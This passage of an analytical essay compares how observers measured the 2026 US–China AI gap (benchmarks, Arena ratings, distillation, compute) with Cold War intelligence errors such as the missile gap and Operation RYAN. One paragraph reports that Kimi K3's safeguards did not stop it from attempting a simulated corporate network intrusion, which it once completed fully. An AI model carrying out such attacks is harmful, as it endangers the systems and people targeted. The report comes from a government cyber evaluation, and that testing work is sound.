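| Source | What it compared | Measure | Gap |
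|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | Benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models | Computer security only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | Capabilities index | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | Capabilities index | 4 months, or 8 points, on average |
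| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model | LiveBench score | 3% |

### Why a small percentage can hide a long lag

CAISI's formula shows that a percentage comparing two rivals' scores on the same day may reveal little about the lag between them, meaning how many months apart they reached the same score.

GPT-5.5 was 460 points above V4, which multiplies the odds of solving any given task by about 12.5. The same difference in ability can produce a large or small gap in success rates, depending on how hard the tasks are. If V4 solves a certain kind of task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easier kind that V4 solves 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.7 percent of the time, a gap of under three points.

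The actual results followed this pattern. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI scored V4 at 97 percent and GPT-5.5 at 100. On its private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores would think China had caught up.

LiveBench is somewhat harder for the best models, but an average can still hide large differences on the hardest questions. The 3 percent gap is also a share of the leader's score. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, about 14 percent more than the 16.6 Anthropic's lost. Lea himself warned that such rankings shift, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Some of the change since April could still be real progress, because V4.1 Flash came out about five months after V4 Pro.

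Newspapers often quote the figure without giving its source or limits. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the 3 percent gap "the lowest on record". That is true of Bloomberg Intelligence's own series, which stood at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

Percentages are even less useful for ratings that have no natural zero. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent, citing Stanford University's AI Index. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model. These ratings come from Arena, which asks people to choose between two models' answers. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points higher,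 the gap between the same models would have been 1.6 percent. If the ratings work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means people preferred the American model about 56 percent of the time.

Lags in months are also hard to calculate, because companies release models at irregular intervals. The blogger scaling01 sets out three ways of calculating them in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January and a better one scores 110 in July. In October a Chinese model scores 105. It is nine months behind the American model it has passed, three months behind the one it hasn't reached, and six months behind a straight line drawn between the two. The blogger prefers the line, which is sensible if progress is fairly steady but misleading if it comes in jumps.

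Epoch AI's figures give different estimates of the gap between open and closed models in 2026, depending on how it is measured. The average gap was eight points on Epoch's index, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI about eight months apart. Epoch reports that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an eight-point gain would take about seven months at that pace. Yet the average lag by release date was only four months.

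Both can be right if the leaders have recently made a large jump. When a much better American model appears, the gap in points widens immediately. The lag doesn't change at first, because the Chinese model still matches the same older American one. It then grows each month until a Chinese model makes the same jump. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made some of the largest gains in computer security it had recorded. It warned that its four-to-seven-month lag did not predict when open-weight models would match those gains.

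Comparing models over several years is also difficult. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap throughout, because people design each benchmark for the models of its time. As a test ages, it becomes too easy for all the models, so the gap seems to close. On a new test, weaker models may all score near zero, which makes it hard to tell how far apart they are.

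### Kimi K3, July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The reaction resembled the one to DeepSeek's R1 eighteen months earlier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that the American lead "is gone" and that K3 threatened the foundations of America's AI boom. Cloutier and colleagues describe a renewed fear that summer that open models would cut the profits of companies selling closed ones.

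A day earlier, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had been more careful. It noted that K3 had been available for only hours, that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability, and that nobody outside Moonshot could inspect the weights until 27 July. It added that K3 was not especially cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that K3 cost $0.94 per task in its tests, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.32 for GLM-5.2. Moonshot had raised its price for output from $4 to $15 per million tokens.

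K3's best-known result was in front-end coding, or writing the part of a website or program that users see. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives K3's Arena rating as 1,679, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. No Chinese model had led that ranking before. On the same assumption about ratings, people would choose K3's work over Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. K3 led in producing pages that people liked, but the ranking did not show how it would handle problems that few people can judge by looking.

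K3 solved about 39 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The Decoder describes this result as far behind the best Western models.

The widest gap was in computer security. The British and American institutes tested K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the release. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model gets partial credit as it moves from triggering a crash to running its own code on the target, the most dangerous outcome. K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the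 41 tasks.

K3 did better on a simulated attack on a company network, which the testers thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

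These results were preliminary. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests on the hosted version. Their overall rating of K3's cybersecurity ability relied on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their ratings of other models.

The evidence suggests that K3 continued an existing Chinese trend. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap had already fallen from 9 to 6 percent by June, before K3 was public, and Lea says in ChinaTechNews that Kimi showed Zhipu's success "was not a one-off". *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Moonshot itself placed K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of GPT-5.5. That would put K3 about three months behind, close to Epoch's four-month average for open-weight models in 2026. DeepSeek's V4 had looked several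 months more advanced on the company's own tests than on the government's, so K3's true lag was probably longer.

### A wider gap by November

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 27 November 2026) suggested that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. It gave a score of 65 for Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is a gap of 28 percent, less than two months after the headlines about a 3 percent gap. The models and the test had both changed, so the two figures don't show that China lost ground that quickly.

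Ahmed also makes the easy mistake of treating Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag as though it described AI in general. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only computer security, where Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Readers who compare that number with Epoch's four-month average might think the gap had grown by half, although the two figures cover different skills.

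Ahmed blames chip export controls and new American measures against distillation. Both could slow Chinese companies, but a single newer American model could widen a gap in scores even if they had not slowed. Results from several more Chinese releases would be better evidence of whether they have.

### What testing cannot reveal

Outsiders can't test a model its developer hasn't released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Epoch dates models by public release, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months. Chinese developers seem to release theirs more quickly. The article therefore adds about two months to the American lead. This is a guess, and it assumes that no Chinese company or agency has a much stronger unreleased model.

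Outsiders have more trouble counting a Chinese developer's chips than its models' parameters. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot's disclosures mention Nvidia chips made for export and an unnamed second supplier. Critics have accused Moonshot of also using restricted American chips in other countries, such as Thailand. According to Heffernan, the Chinese embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded". Outsiders can't check the accusations by examining K3's weights, because a model looks the same whichever chips trained it.

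Outsiders know more about the spending of the large listed companies than about that of the start-ups. Heffernan quotes a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026, more than seven times the $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. These figures include buildings and equipment for every kind of AI work, but exclude independent developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, reports that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

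### How much comes from distillation

If Chinese companies have so few chips, their models are surprisingly good. Many Americans attribute this to distillation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's "apparent progress" depended on abilities extracted from American models.

The best evidence concerns attempts to train models on a rival's output. ChinaTalk summarises disclosures in which Anthropic counted 16 million suspicious exchanges with its models by February, about 13 million of them from the Chinese company MiniMax, which concentrated on coding. A campaign linked to Alibaba in September involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. These accusations come from a competitor, though one with access to its own records. They show that somebody collected a great deal of output, but not how much it improved the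 resulting models.

IFP estimated from past progress that the 16-fold difference in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months. Using limited evidence, including DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling R1, it calculated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of computing power would account for a little over three months. Distillation would therefore help a Chinese company about as much as two doublings, or having four times the chips.

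The remaining lag of 6.5 months is close to Epoch's average of seven. But this agreement is weaker support than it looks, because other advantages could account for the same gap. ChinaTalk lists several advantages of following a leader. A company that waits can read about methods that have already worked, buy last year's training data at a discount, hire people who know what to try, or steal secrets. According to the article, these make the total benefit somewhat larger than IFP's figure.

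Chinese engineers may also use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, since American companies can run more experiments and can copy any method the Chinese publish. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, gives Chinese developers more credit, telling The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3's first place in front-end coding gives him some support, because a model that only imitated Fable 5 would be unlikely to beat it. But a company can start with copied examples and then improve the model with its own training, so first place doesn't rule out a large contribution from distillation.

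New defences may provide a better test of how much distillation helps Chinese companies. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data collected by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. If distillation has been shortening the Chinese lag by six months and the defences hold, the lag should lengthen noticeably over the following year. If it doesn't, either distillation mattered less than IFP thought or Chinese companies found another way to get the data. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude in China and sometimes sells customers' conversations as training data. It also notes that hiding the reasoning leaves the model's code and actions visible,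 which is much of what a coding model needs to learn.

### The view from China

The leading American companies keep their weights closed, so Chinese observers face much the same difficulty. They can use public versions of American models, though often only through foreign intermediaries, but they can't examine the models' internals or run them without the developer's safeguards. In the joint test of K3, UK AISI and CAISI had versions of American models with those safeguards switched off. A Chinese laboratory running ExploitBench on the public versions would meet more refusals and might underestimate what the models could do.

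Outsiders know more about the training compute of several important Chinese models than about that of their American rivals. Epoch AI labels its training compute estimates for DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1 "confident" and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative", and it has no estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. If American companies also hold back their best models for months before release, a Chinese analyst who relies on public releases will underestimate the American frontier.

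The United States is a closed rival from China's point of view. China is only partly closed, since its companies publish many of their models but reveal little about their chips, spending and unreleased work.

### General AI or wide use

Officials in Washington often describe a race to artificial general intelligence. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" (quoted by 80,000 Hours) and that every month therefore counted. His conclusion depends on both how far behind China is and what it wants.

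One view is that Beijing mainly wants to put AI to use. *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* ("The AI Race Is Getting Out of Control"), a Russian-language article in Minval Politika, sets out this argument from the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. The main evidence is China's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025. The plan aims to spread AI through the economy, as an earlier plan did with the internet, to raise productivity and cope with an ageing and shrinking workforce. It sets targets of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but does not make clear what the percentages count. Much of the planned use in factories and logistics needs only small, specialised models.

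*Foreign Policy* compares Washington's attention to the best models with the Air Force's forecast of 500 Soviet missiles. The comparison works as a warning about mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. It works less well for judging capability, since anyone can download DeepSeek's V4 and test it.

The companies' behaviour partly supports this view. Most give their best models away and charge little to run them, which makes more sense as a way to win users than to keep a technical lead. The House Homeland Security Committee agrees that wide use is the goal but sees it as a threat. It calls the release of open-weight models a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on China, and compares it to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American telephone networks. But a company with few foreign customers and too few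 chips to serve them would have its own reasons to release weights, so the practice is not strong evidence of a state plan.

Chinese companies' statements and spending, however, suggest that they are interested in more than simple factory tasks. DeepSeek has said since its first year that it aims to build general AI. In June 2026 Zhipu's founder told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's top model within the year (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*). Moonshot made the expensive choice to build the largest open-weight model in existence. By some estimates in Heffernan, capital spending by the large Chinese companies was growing by more than 80 percent a year, slightly faster than that of their American competitors.

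Founders also have reasons to sound ambitious, since they need investors and talented staff. Their aims may differ from the government's, just as those of American companies and agencies do. A founder can pursue general AI while officials support his company because its models are useful to factories. The official plan is better evidence about the state, but it is a public document, and a government that publishes adoption targets can still fund something more ambitious.

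The lag doesn't settle the question either. China might be six months behind because it wants only wide use and is content to follow, or because it is racing as hard as it can with a sixteenth of the computing power. It would help to know how Chinese companies divide their chips between training ever larger models and serving customers, and whether the state gives priority to training, but neither the companies nor the government publishes those figures.

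## Why secrecy produced errors in both directions

The table below compares the main cases and adds one in which Moscow was the observer. It leaves out the 2026 measurements of Chinese AI because there are no later findings yet to check them against. Each error is classed as an underestimate or overestimate of the rival's ability or hostility, so a date that was too late counts as an underestimate and a cost that was too low as an overestimate.

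| What outsiders judged | Estimate | Later finding | Direction | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the first Soviet atomic bomb | Mid-1953 (August 1949) | August 1949 | Underestimate | Radioactive debris |
| Bison bombers in service, mid-1960 | 500 (January 1957) | Fewer than 100 ever built | Overestimate | Few aircraft entered service; U-2 photographs |
| Date of the first Soviet satellite | Possible in 1957 (March 1957) | October 1957 | Agencies correct, public surprised | The launch |
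| Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 (February 1960) | 4 | Overestimate | Satellite photographs, tests of new missiles, an agent |
| Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba | "Highly unlikely" (September 1962) | Present by October 1962 | Underestimate | U-2 photographs |
| Soviet industry run by self-teaching computers | By 1970 (October 1962) | No such system | Overestimate | The passage of time |
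| Soviet ICBM launchers, 11 forecasts for years up to 1972 | On average, 67% of the later count | 1,618 in 1972, including those under construction | Underestimate | Satellite counts of new silos |
| Agility of the MiG-25 | Better than any Western fighter (early 1970s) | Heavy, with poor turning on full tanks | Overestimate | A defector's aircraft |
| Backfire bombers built by early 1984 | Perhaps 500 (1976) | 235 | Overestimate | Slow production |
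| American plans for a nuclear first strike | Possibly under way (Moscow, 1981–83) | No attack came | Overestimate | No single event; the fear faded after 1984 |
| China's lag in AI | Two years (before January 2025) | Four to seven months, judging by two DeepSeek models | Underestimate | Models that anyone could test |
| Cost of DeepSeek's model | $5.6 million (January 2025) | That paid for one training run; outside estimates of the whole were about $100 million | Overestimate | A closer reading of DeepSeek's own report |

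American officials expected far too many Soviet ICBM launchers in 1960 and too few for most of the next decade, so a constant tendency to exaggerate can't explain both errors.

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the American political scientist Robert Jervis offered an explanation for errors in both directions. He argued that decision-makers fit new information into theories they already hold, and that they rely on those theories more when the information is more ambiguous. He cites an experiment in which psychologists showed people playing cards, some with the suit colours reversed. People needed a longer look to recognise a black diamond than an ordinary card, and at first they sometimes mistook the altered cards for normal ones.

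Secrecy makes evidence ambiguous, so observers rely more on what they already believed. They tend to underestimate a rival they think is backward and overestimate one they think is ambitious.

### Where the expectations came from

Analysts often had to forecast from a few sightings. The Army thought the evidence supported a production rate that would have raised the total from 40 Bisons to between 124 and 166 by mid-1959, but the agencies forecast 700. The first 40 aircraft were compatible with either forecast, so nearly all of the difference came from analysts' assumptions about Soviet plans. In January 2025, investors similarly drew conclusions about the cost of a whole industry from one company's training run.

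When secrecy left gaps in what analysts knew, they often filled them by mirror-imaging, assuming that a rival would act as their own country would. This led American analysts to expect too many Soviet bombers in the 1950s and too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s.

Using one's own country as a model can still be reasonable. Soviet and American builders both needed concrete, rail cars and workers to install a large missile, so Roland Inlow and Edward Proctor of the CIA could ask American contractors what a force of 500 would require. The analogy is less reliable for a government's choices, and it can fail even for engineering when the rival has a shortcut, as the Soviets did in 1949 with their spies. Sometimes the United States also had too little experience of its own to draw on. In notes the CIA has released, Howard Stoertz listed America's inadequate "base of missile experience" among the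 main causes of the missile gap.

Jervis adds that governments tend to see a rival as more centralised and coordinated than it is, because they see its finished policy but not the bargaining behind it. During the scare over Soviet cybernetics, for example, Arthur Schlesinger described an "all-out" national commitment that competing ministries never agreed to carry out. Secrecy makes this mistake easier because a closed government hides its internal disputes as well as its weapons.

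Contempt for a rival's ability is harder to document, since few officials write it down. The head of American naval intelligence reportedly refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb, which a lack of evidence can't easily explain after 1949. The Cipher Brief wrote that DeepSeek had proved Chinese developers could innovate and were "not just imitating", which implies that many readers had thought otherwise. But a low estimate doesn't by itself show contempt. The analysts who misdated the Soviet bomb reasoned mainly from uranium supplies, and could have made the same mistake about a country they admired.

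Bluffing works best when it confirms what observers already suspect, as Nikita Khrushchev's 1959 claim to be mass-producing missiles did. Jervis notes that officials who judge a rival's intentions must always allow for deception. This caution protects them against false claims, but it also gives them a reason to dismiss true ones. In 1957, Colonel Jack White of the CIA refused to believe Soviet announcements about a satellite that turned out to be true.

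Some observers also gained from alarm. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 missile estimate supported the short-term interests of the military services that wrote them. The services may still have believed what they wrote, since people who spend their careers on bombers can come to think that bombers matter most. Jervis describes an experiment in which business executives from several departments read the same case and had to recommend what was best for the whole company, but their answers reflected the concerns of their own departments.

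Civilian agencies have interests too. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, wrote that the agency could avoid bending facts because it wasn't tied to any particular military hardware. Jervis replied that the CIA had its own reason to see spying and covert action as vital, because it would lose its special place in government if they stopped mattering. Missile makers such as Convair, and American AI developers who want tighter export controls, have faced similar temptations. But a motive is only a reason to check a claim more carefully. The Army and Navy also had budgets to protect, and their missile figures were the most accurate.

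Observers also neglected public evidence, such as the Soviet satellite announcements and DeepSeek's papers. People seldom study what a rival publishes if they think it can only follow, so their low opinion of it can go uncorrected.

### What a blank photograph is worth

Observers also disagreed about how to interpret a search that found nothing. A simplified example shows why, with hypothetical numbers rather than figures from the actual American search.

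Suppose aircraft have photographed 5 percent of a country, chosen without knowledge of where its missile sites are. Interpreters recognise every site in the pictures. If the country has n sites, each placed independently of the others, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ

The chance that a search finds nothing is about 0.6 percent if the country has 100 sites and about 81 percent if it has four. A blank search is therefore about 138 times as likely with four sites as with 100, which makes it strong evidence for the smaller force.

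If the builders instead put all their sites in one small district, the aircraft either photographed that district or missed it. The chance of seeing no sites is then 95 percent whether there are four or 100, so finding none is almost no evidence of how many exist.

Concealment has a similar effect. If the sites are scattered but so well hidden that interpreters recognise only one in ten of those they photograph, each site has a 0.5 percent chance of being found.

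| How the sites are arranged | Chance of seeing none of 100 | Chance of seeing none of 4 | How much more likely a blank search is with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered and easy to recognise | 0.6% | 81% | 138 times |
| Scattered, with nine in ten overlooked | 61% | 98% | 1.6 times |
| All in one district | 95% | 95% | no more likely |

Suppose an analyst initially thinks that 100 sites are ten times as likely as four, and then a search finds none. If he believes that the sites are scattered and visible, he should now think four about 14 times as likely as 100. If he believes that interpreters miss nine sites in ten, he should still think 100 about six times as likely as four. If he believes that the sites are all in one district, he should not change his mind at all.

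In 1960 the Air Force and the CIA were in roughly this position. Air Force intelligence blamed the lack of confirmed sites on poor coverage and Soviet concealment, which resembles the reasoning in the lower rows of the table. Proctor and Inlow's reasoning was closer to the top row, because the workers and factories behind a large programme would have left signs in many places, not just one unphotographed district. Parkinson and Potter write that gaps in the photographs could explain why nobody had found launch sites, but not why all these other signs were missing.

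The CIA as a whole did not go that far. Stoertz records that the estimators decided they could not treat the lack of firm evidence as evidence that there were no missiles. Dulles still expected 400 launchers by mid-1963. In June 1961 the agencies wrote that they might have found nothing because their coverage was limited and Soviet security was good, or because the deployment was small, and they did not choose between the two explanations.

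Both sides could therefore have reasoned correctly from the same photographs. They disagreed about how the Soviets would arrange and hide their sites, which Soviet secrecy also concealed. The dispute became easier to settle in 1961, when satellites covered more than half of the most likely areas and interpreters learned what a Soviet launch site looked like. With half the country photographed, a search would miss four scattered, recognisable sites only about 6 percent of the time. It would miss sites grouped in a single district half the time, so knowing where to look mattered as much as total coverage.

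### Operation RYAN, 1981–83

Operation RYAN suggests that a closed state did not find it easier to judge an open one, though it should have if secrecy were the main cause of these errors. RYAN, named from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet intelligence programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, spoke secretly to its officers in March and May 1981 about watching for a US attack. Relying on the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, Fischer (1997) reports in the CIA monograph *A Cold War Conundrum* that Andropov bluntly said the United States was preparing one. Andropov is more guarded in the passages published from KGB files in Ukraine by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington. There he orders officers "not to miss" preparations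 for a strike but doesn't say they had found any.

The KGB also used a computer model to judge the danger. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the same group of outside advisers that had pressed for Team B, describes the model from intelligence reports in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The model combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data, and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its operators considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent and preferred 70. In 1984 they calculated 45 percent. If the figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military were supposed to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

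The model's operators assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. Even a perfect measurement of relative power could not test that assumption. They reportedly chose their data from the factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. The model's influence is unclear, but the Board found no evidence that the Soviet leadership had tied any military plans to its results.

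In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations abroad a list of 20 tasks for detecting preparations for an attack. These included reporting on evacuation plans for government leaders, the amount of blood in blood banks and the activities of church leaders. A sign is useful only if it is much more common before an attack than at other times, and blood supplies change for many ordinary reasons. The National Security Archive judges many of the indicators very poor, but thinks others, such as activity at missile depots, might have given real warning.

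The KGB relied heavily on East Germany, whose foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, set up a special staff and a centre that watched for signs day and night. He later called the work "a burdensome waste of time", but said nobody could question the orders. An organisation can therefore gather a great deal of information about a danger that its senior people don't believe in.

American openness did not resolve Soviet fears of a first strike, and may have made them worse. Wolf recalled that Andropov, in a gloomy conversation in February 1980, cited statements by President Jimmy Carter, his adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and Pentagon spokesmen as proof that Washington would consider striking first in some circumstances. Carter's published defence budget of more than $157 billion also worried the Kremlin. This information was accurate and public, but it was consistent with both deterrence and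 attack. Jervis warns that people often count evidence as proof of their theory when it would fit another theory equally well.

His example is the German invasion of Norway in 1940. The British and Norwegians had detected German ships heading north, but they expected the ships to break out into the Atlantic. Both voyages would have started the same way, so the sighting seemed to confirm what they already believed. An American military build-up in the early 1980s could similarly look like preparation for war to someone who already feared one.

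The United States was also less open than its budget debates suggest. From February 1981 it sent ships and aircraft close to the Soviet Union in operations meant to unsettle Soviet commanders. According to Fischer, the operations used sophisticated concealment and deception to get past Soviet warning systems. In April 1983 American naval aircraft probably flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils, north of Japan, during a practice bombing run. NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Soviets calculated could reach their territory in four to six minutes. RYAN is an imperfect test of openness because some of what frightened Moscow was secret.

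Soviet leaders also remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941. Jervis suggests that a painful experience makes a state quicker to see the same danger again, and writes that "those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes."

It is still hard to say who in Moscow believed what. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Andropov was probably the only leader he served who believed an attack could come at any moment. Yet Andropov also told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war", and added that he might be wrong.

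American analysts misjudged this fear. In two special estimates in May and August 1984, they wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and they treated Soviet talk of war mainly as propaganda. Jervis had predicted this kind of mistake, because he thought that people who do not hide their intentions tend to assume others can see them. The Americans knew they were not planning an attack, so they found it hard to believe that the Soviets were unsure.

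The Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that the evidence had never justified such confidence. It recommended that analysts set out each plausible interpretation and rate both how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. An analyst in 1984 might reasonably have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation, but if the fear was real and Washington ignored it, a routine exercise could have contributed to a war. The Board thought American officers had reduced this danger during the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983, when they saw parts of the Soviet forces go on alert and did nothing in response. It attributed their restraint to instinct, because they had no guidance on what the alert might mean.

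Specialists still disagree about Soviet fears of an American attack. In a separate collection, the National Security Archive quotes a CIA journal article that called these fears "exaggerated" but "scarcely insane". It also notes that President Ronald Reagan asked in 1984 whether Soviet leaders truly feared the United States or were only making propaganda, and suggests that both were true. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* notes that historians dispute whether Western actions justified the fear. The documents suggest that some senior Soviet officials seriously considered an American first strike possible and that others used the fear for political purposes. The National Security Archive has found no evidence that the Soviets were about to launch their own missiles.

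### What secrecy does explain

These errors could also occur without secrecy. Sputnik and DeepSeek surprised many people despite public announcements, and Moscow misread a country that published much of its defence policy. Secrecy also did not always cause an error, since the agencies forecast the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers well.

Secrecy widened the range of estimates that a careful person could defend. In June 1961, American estimates of operational Soviet ICBM launchers ran from "a few" to at least 120. Three months later, with better photographs, they ran from 10 to about 50. The services still had the same interests and beliefs, but the new evidence limited how much these could affect their estimates.

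DeepSeek disclosed only some facts about its work. Outsiders could check R1's ability within days, but estimates of the company's total spending remain unconfirmed.

Secrecy also delays correction. The belief in a missile gap lasted almost four years, perhaps partly because a closed rival's secrets usually emerge in fragments. Jervis argues that people can explain away contradictory facts more easily when they arrive one at a time than when many arrive together. According to Stoertz, the estimators deliberately made "relatively gradual adjustments" for two years. Then, within about a year, they learned of the new Soviet missiles and received Oleg Penkovsky's reports and the satellite pictures, and they revised their estimates sharply.

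American officials themselves caused some of the delay by hiding U-2 photographs and lists of suspected missile sites from one another.

More openness would not have corrected every error. In the 1960s, satellites could photograph Soviet silos but not plans for more, and Soviet leaders may not yet have decided how many to build when the Americans made their forecasts.

### The estimates that few people remember

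The table may make intelligence analysts look worse than they were. It uses only a few of the more than a thousand national estimates the agencies wrote. People write histories of the missile gap because it affected an election and a great deal of military spending, but few write about an accurate forecast that led to no dispute.

American analysts were apparently right, for example, about Soviet leaders' wish to avoid war in the late 1940s and about the safety of American missile submarines after 1975. The table's seven overestimates and four underestimates therefore cannot show how often analysts are wrong, or whether they usually overestimate rivals.

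Jervis thinks governments overestimate a rival's hostility more often than they underestimate it. He suggests that some officials regard suspicion as their job, and that assuming the worst can feel safe. But he was writing about intentions, not numbers of weapons, and he offered this as a hypothesis from historical cases. Those cases may overrepresent mistaken fears, since historians have more reason to study a quarrel that grew from one than a quarrel that never began.

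Studying only failures also makes it hard to identify their causes. The assumption that the Soviets would deploy the missiles they tested was wrong for the SS-6 but right for medium-range missiles. Someone who studied only the missile gap would call it an obvious error. Jervis argues that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, and Neville Chamberlain, who was wrong, both fitted ambiguous facts to beliefs they already held. He adds that at the time of a decision, the view that later proves wrong may have at least as much evidence behind it as the correct one. In The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, a review of his later book similarly warns that hindsight creates an illusion of certainty and encourages overconfidence.

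A fairer test would check every forecast in a series, including the forgotten ones. Albert Wohlstetter's comparison of 51 predictions came closer to this than most, but he could use only what the government had declassified.

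## What misjudgement does to a technology race

A wrong estimate does most of its damage when a government acts on it. The missile gap is a common example, though the evidence supports only parts of the usual account. In that account, the United States built 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs because it feared a Soviet lead that did not exist. The Soviets then put missiles in Cuba because they had fallen so far behind, and after backing down there they began the large expansion of their missile force in the later 1960s. If all of this were right, one bad estimate would have shaped more than a decade of the arms race.

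### Did the missile gap produce 1,000 Minutemen?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the usual explanation of how misjudging a rival speeds up a race. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up the race and accept his demands. The Americans could not check the claim, feared they were behind, and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager think the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

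Robert McNamara, who as secretary of defence chose the size of the force, said something similar in a speech in September 1967. He had known in 1961 that the Soviets had very few ICBMs, but they had the industry to build many more, so he had ordered a larger American force in case they did. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He is an important witness, but he was resisting pressure for a large missile defence system at the time, and it helped his case to describe two sides arming out of mutual fear.

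The gap had little influence on the decision to build such a missile. Air Force engineers had worked on large solid-fuel motors since the mid-1950s, before Sputnik. The Air Force won approval to develop Minuteman in February 1958, after the alarm had begun, but the missile had advantages that did not depend on how many missiles the Soviets had. Minuteman missiles were cheap, a small crew could look after many of them, and they could sit ready in their silos for months.

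The size of the force is harder to explain. The table shows the number of Minutemen Washington planned alongside the latest official forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers.

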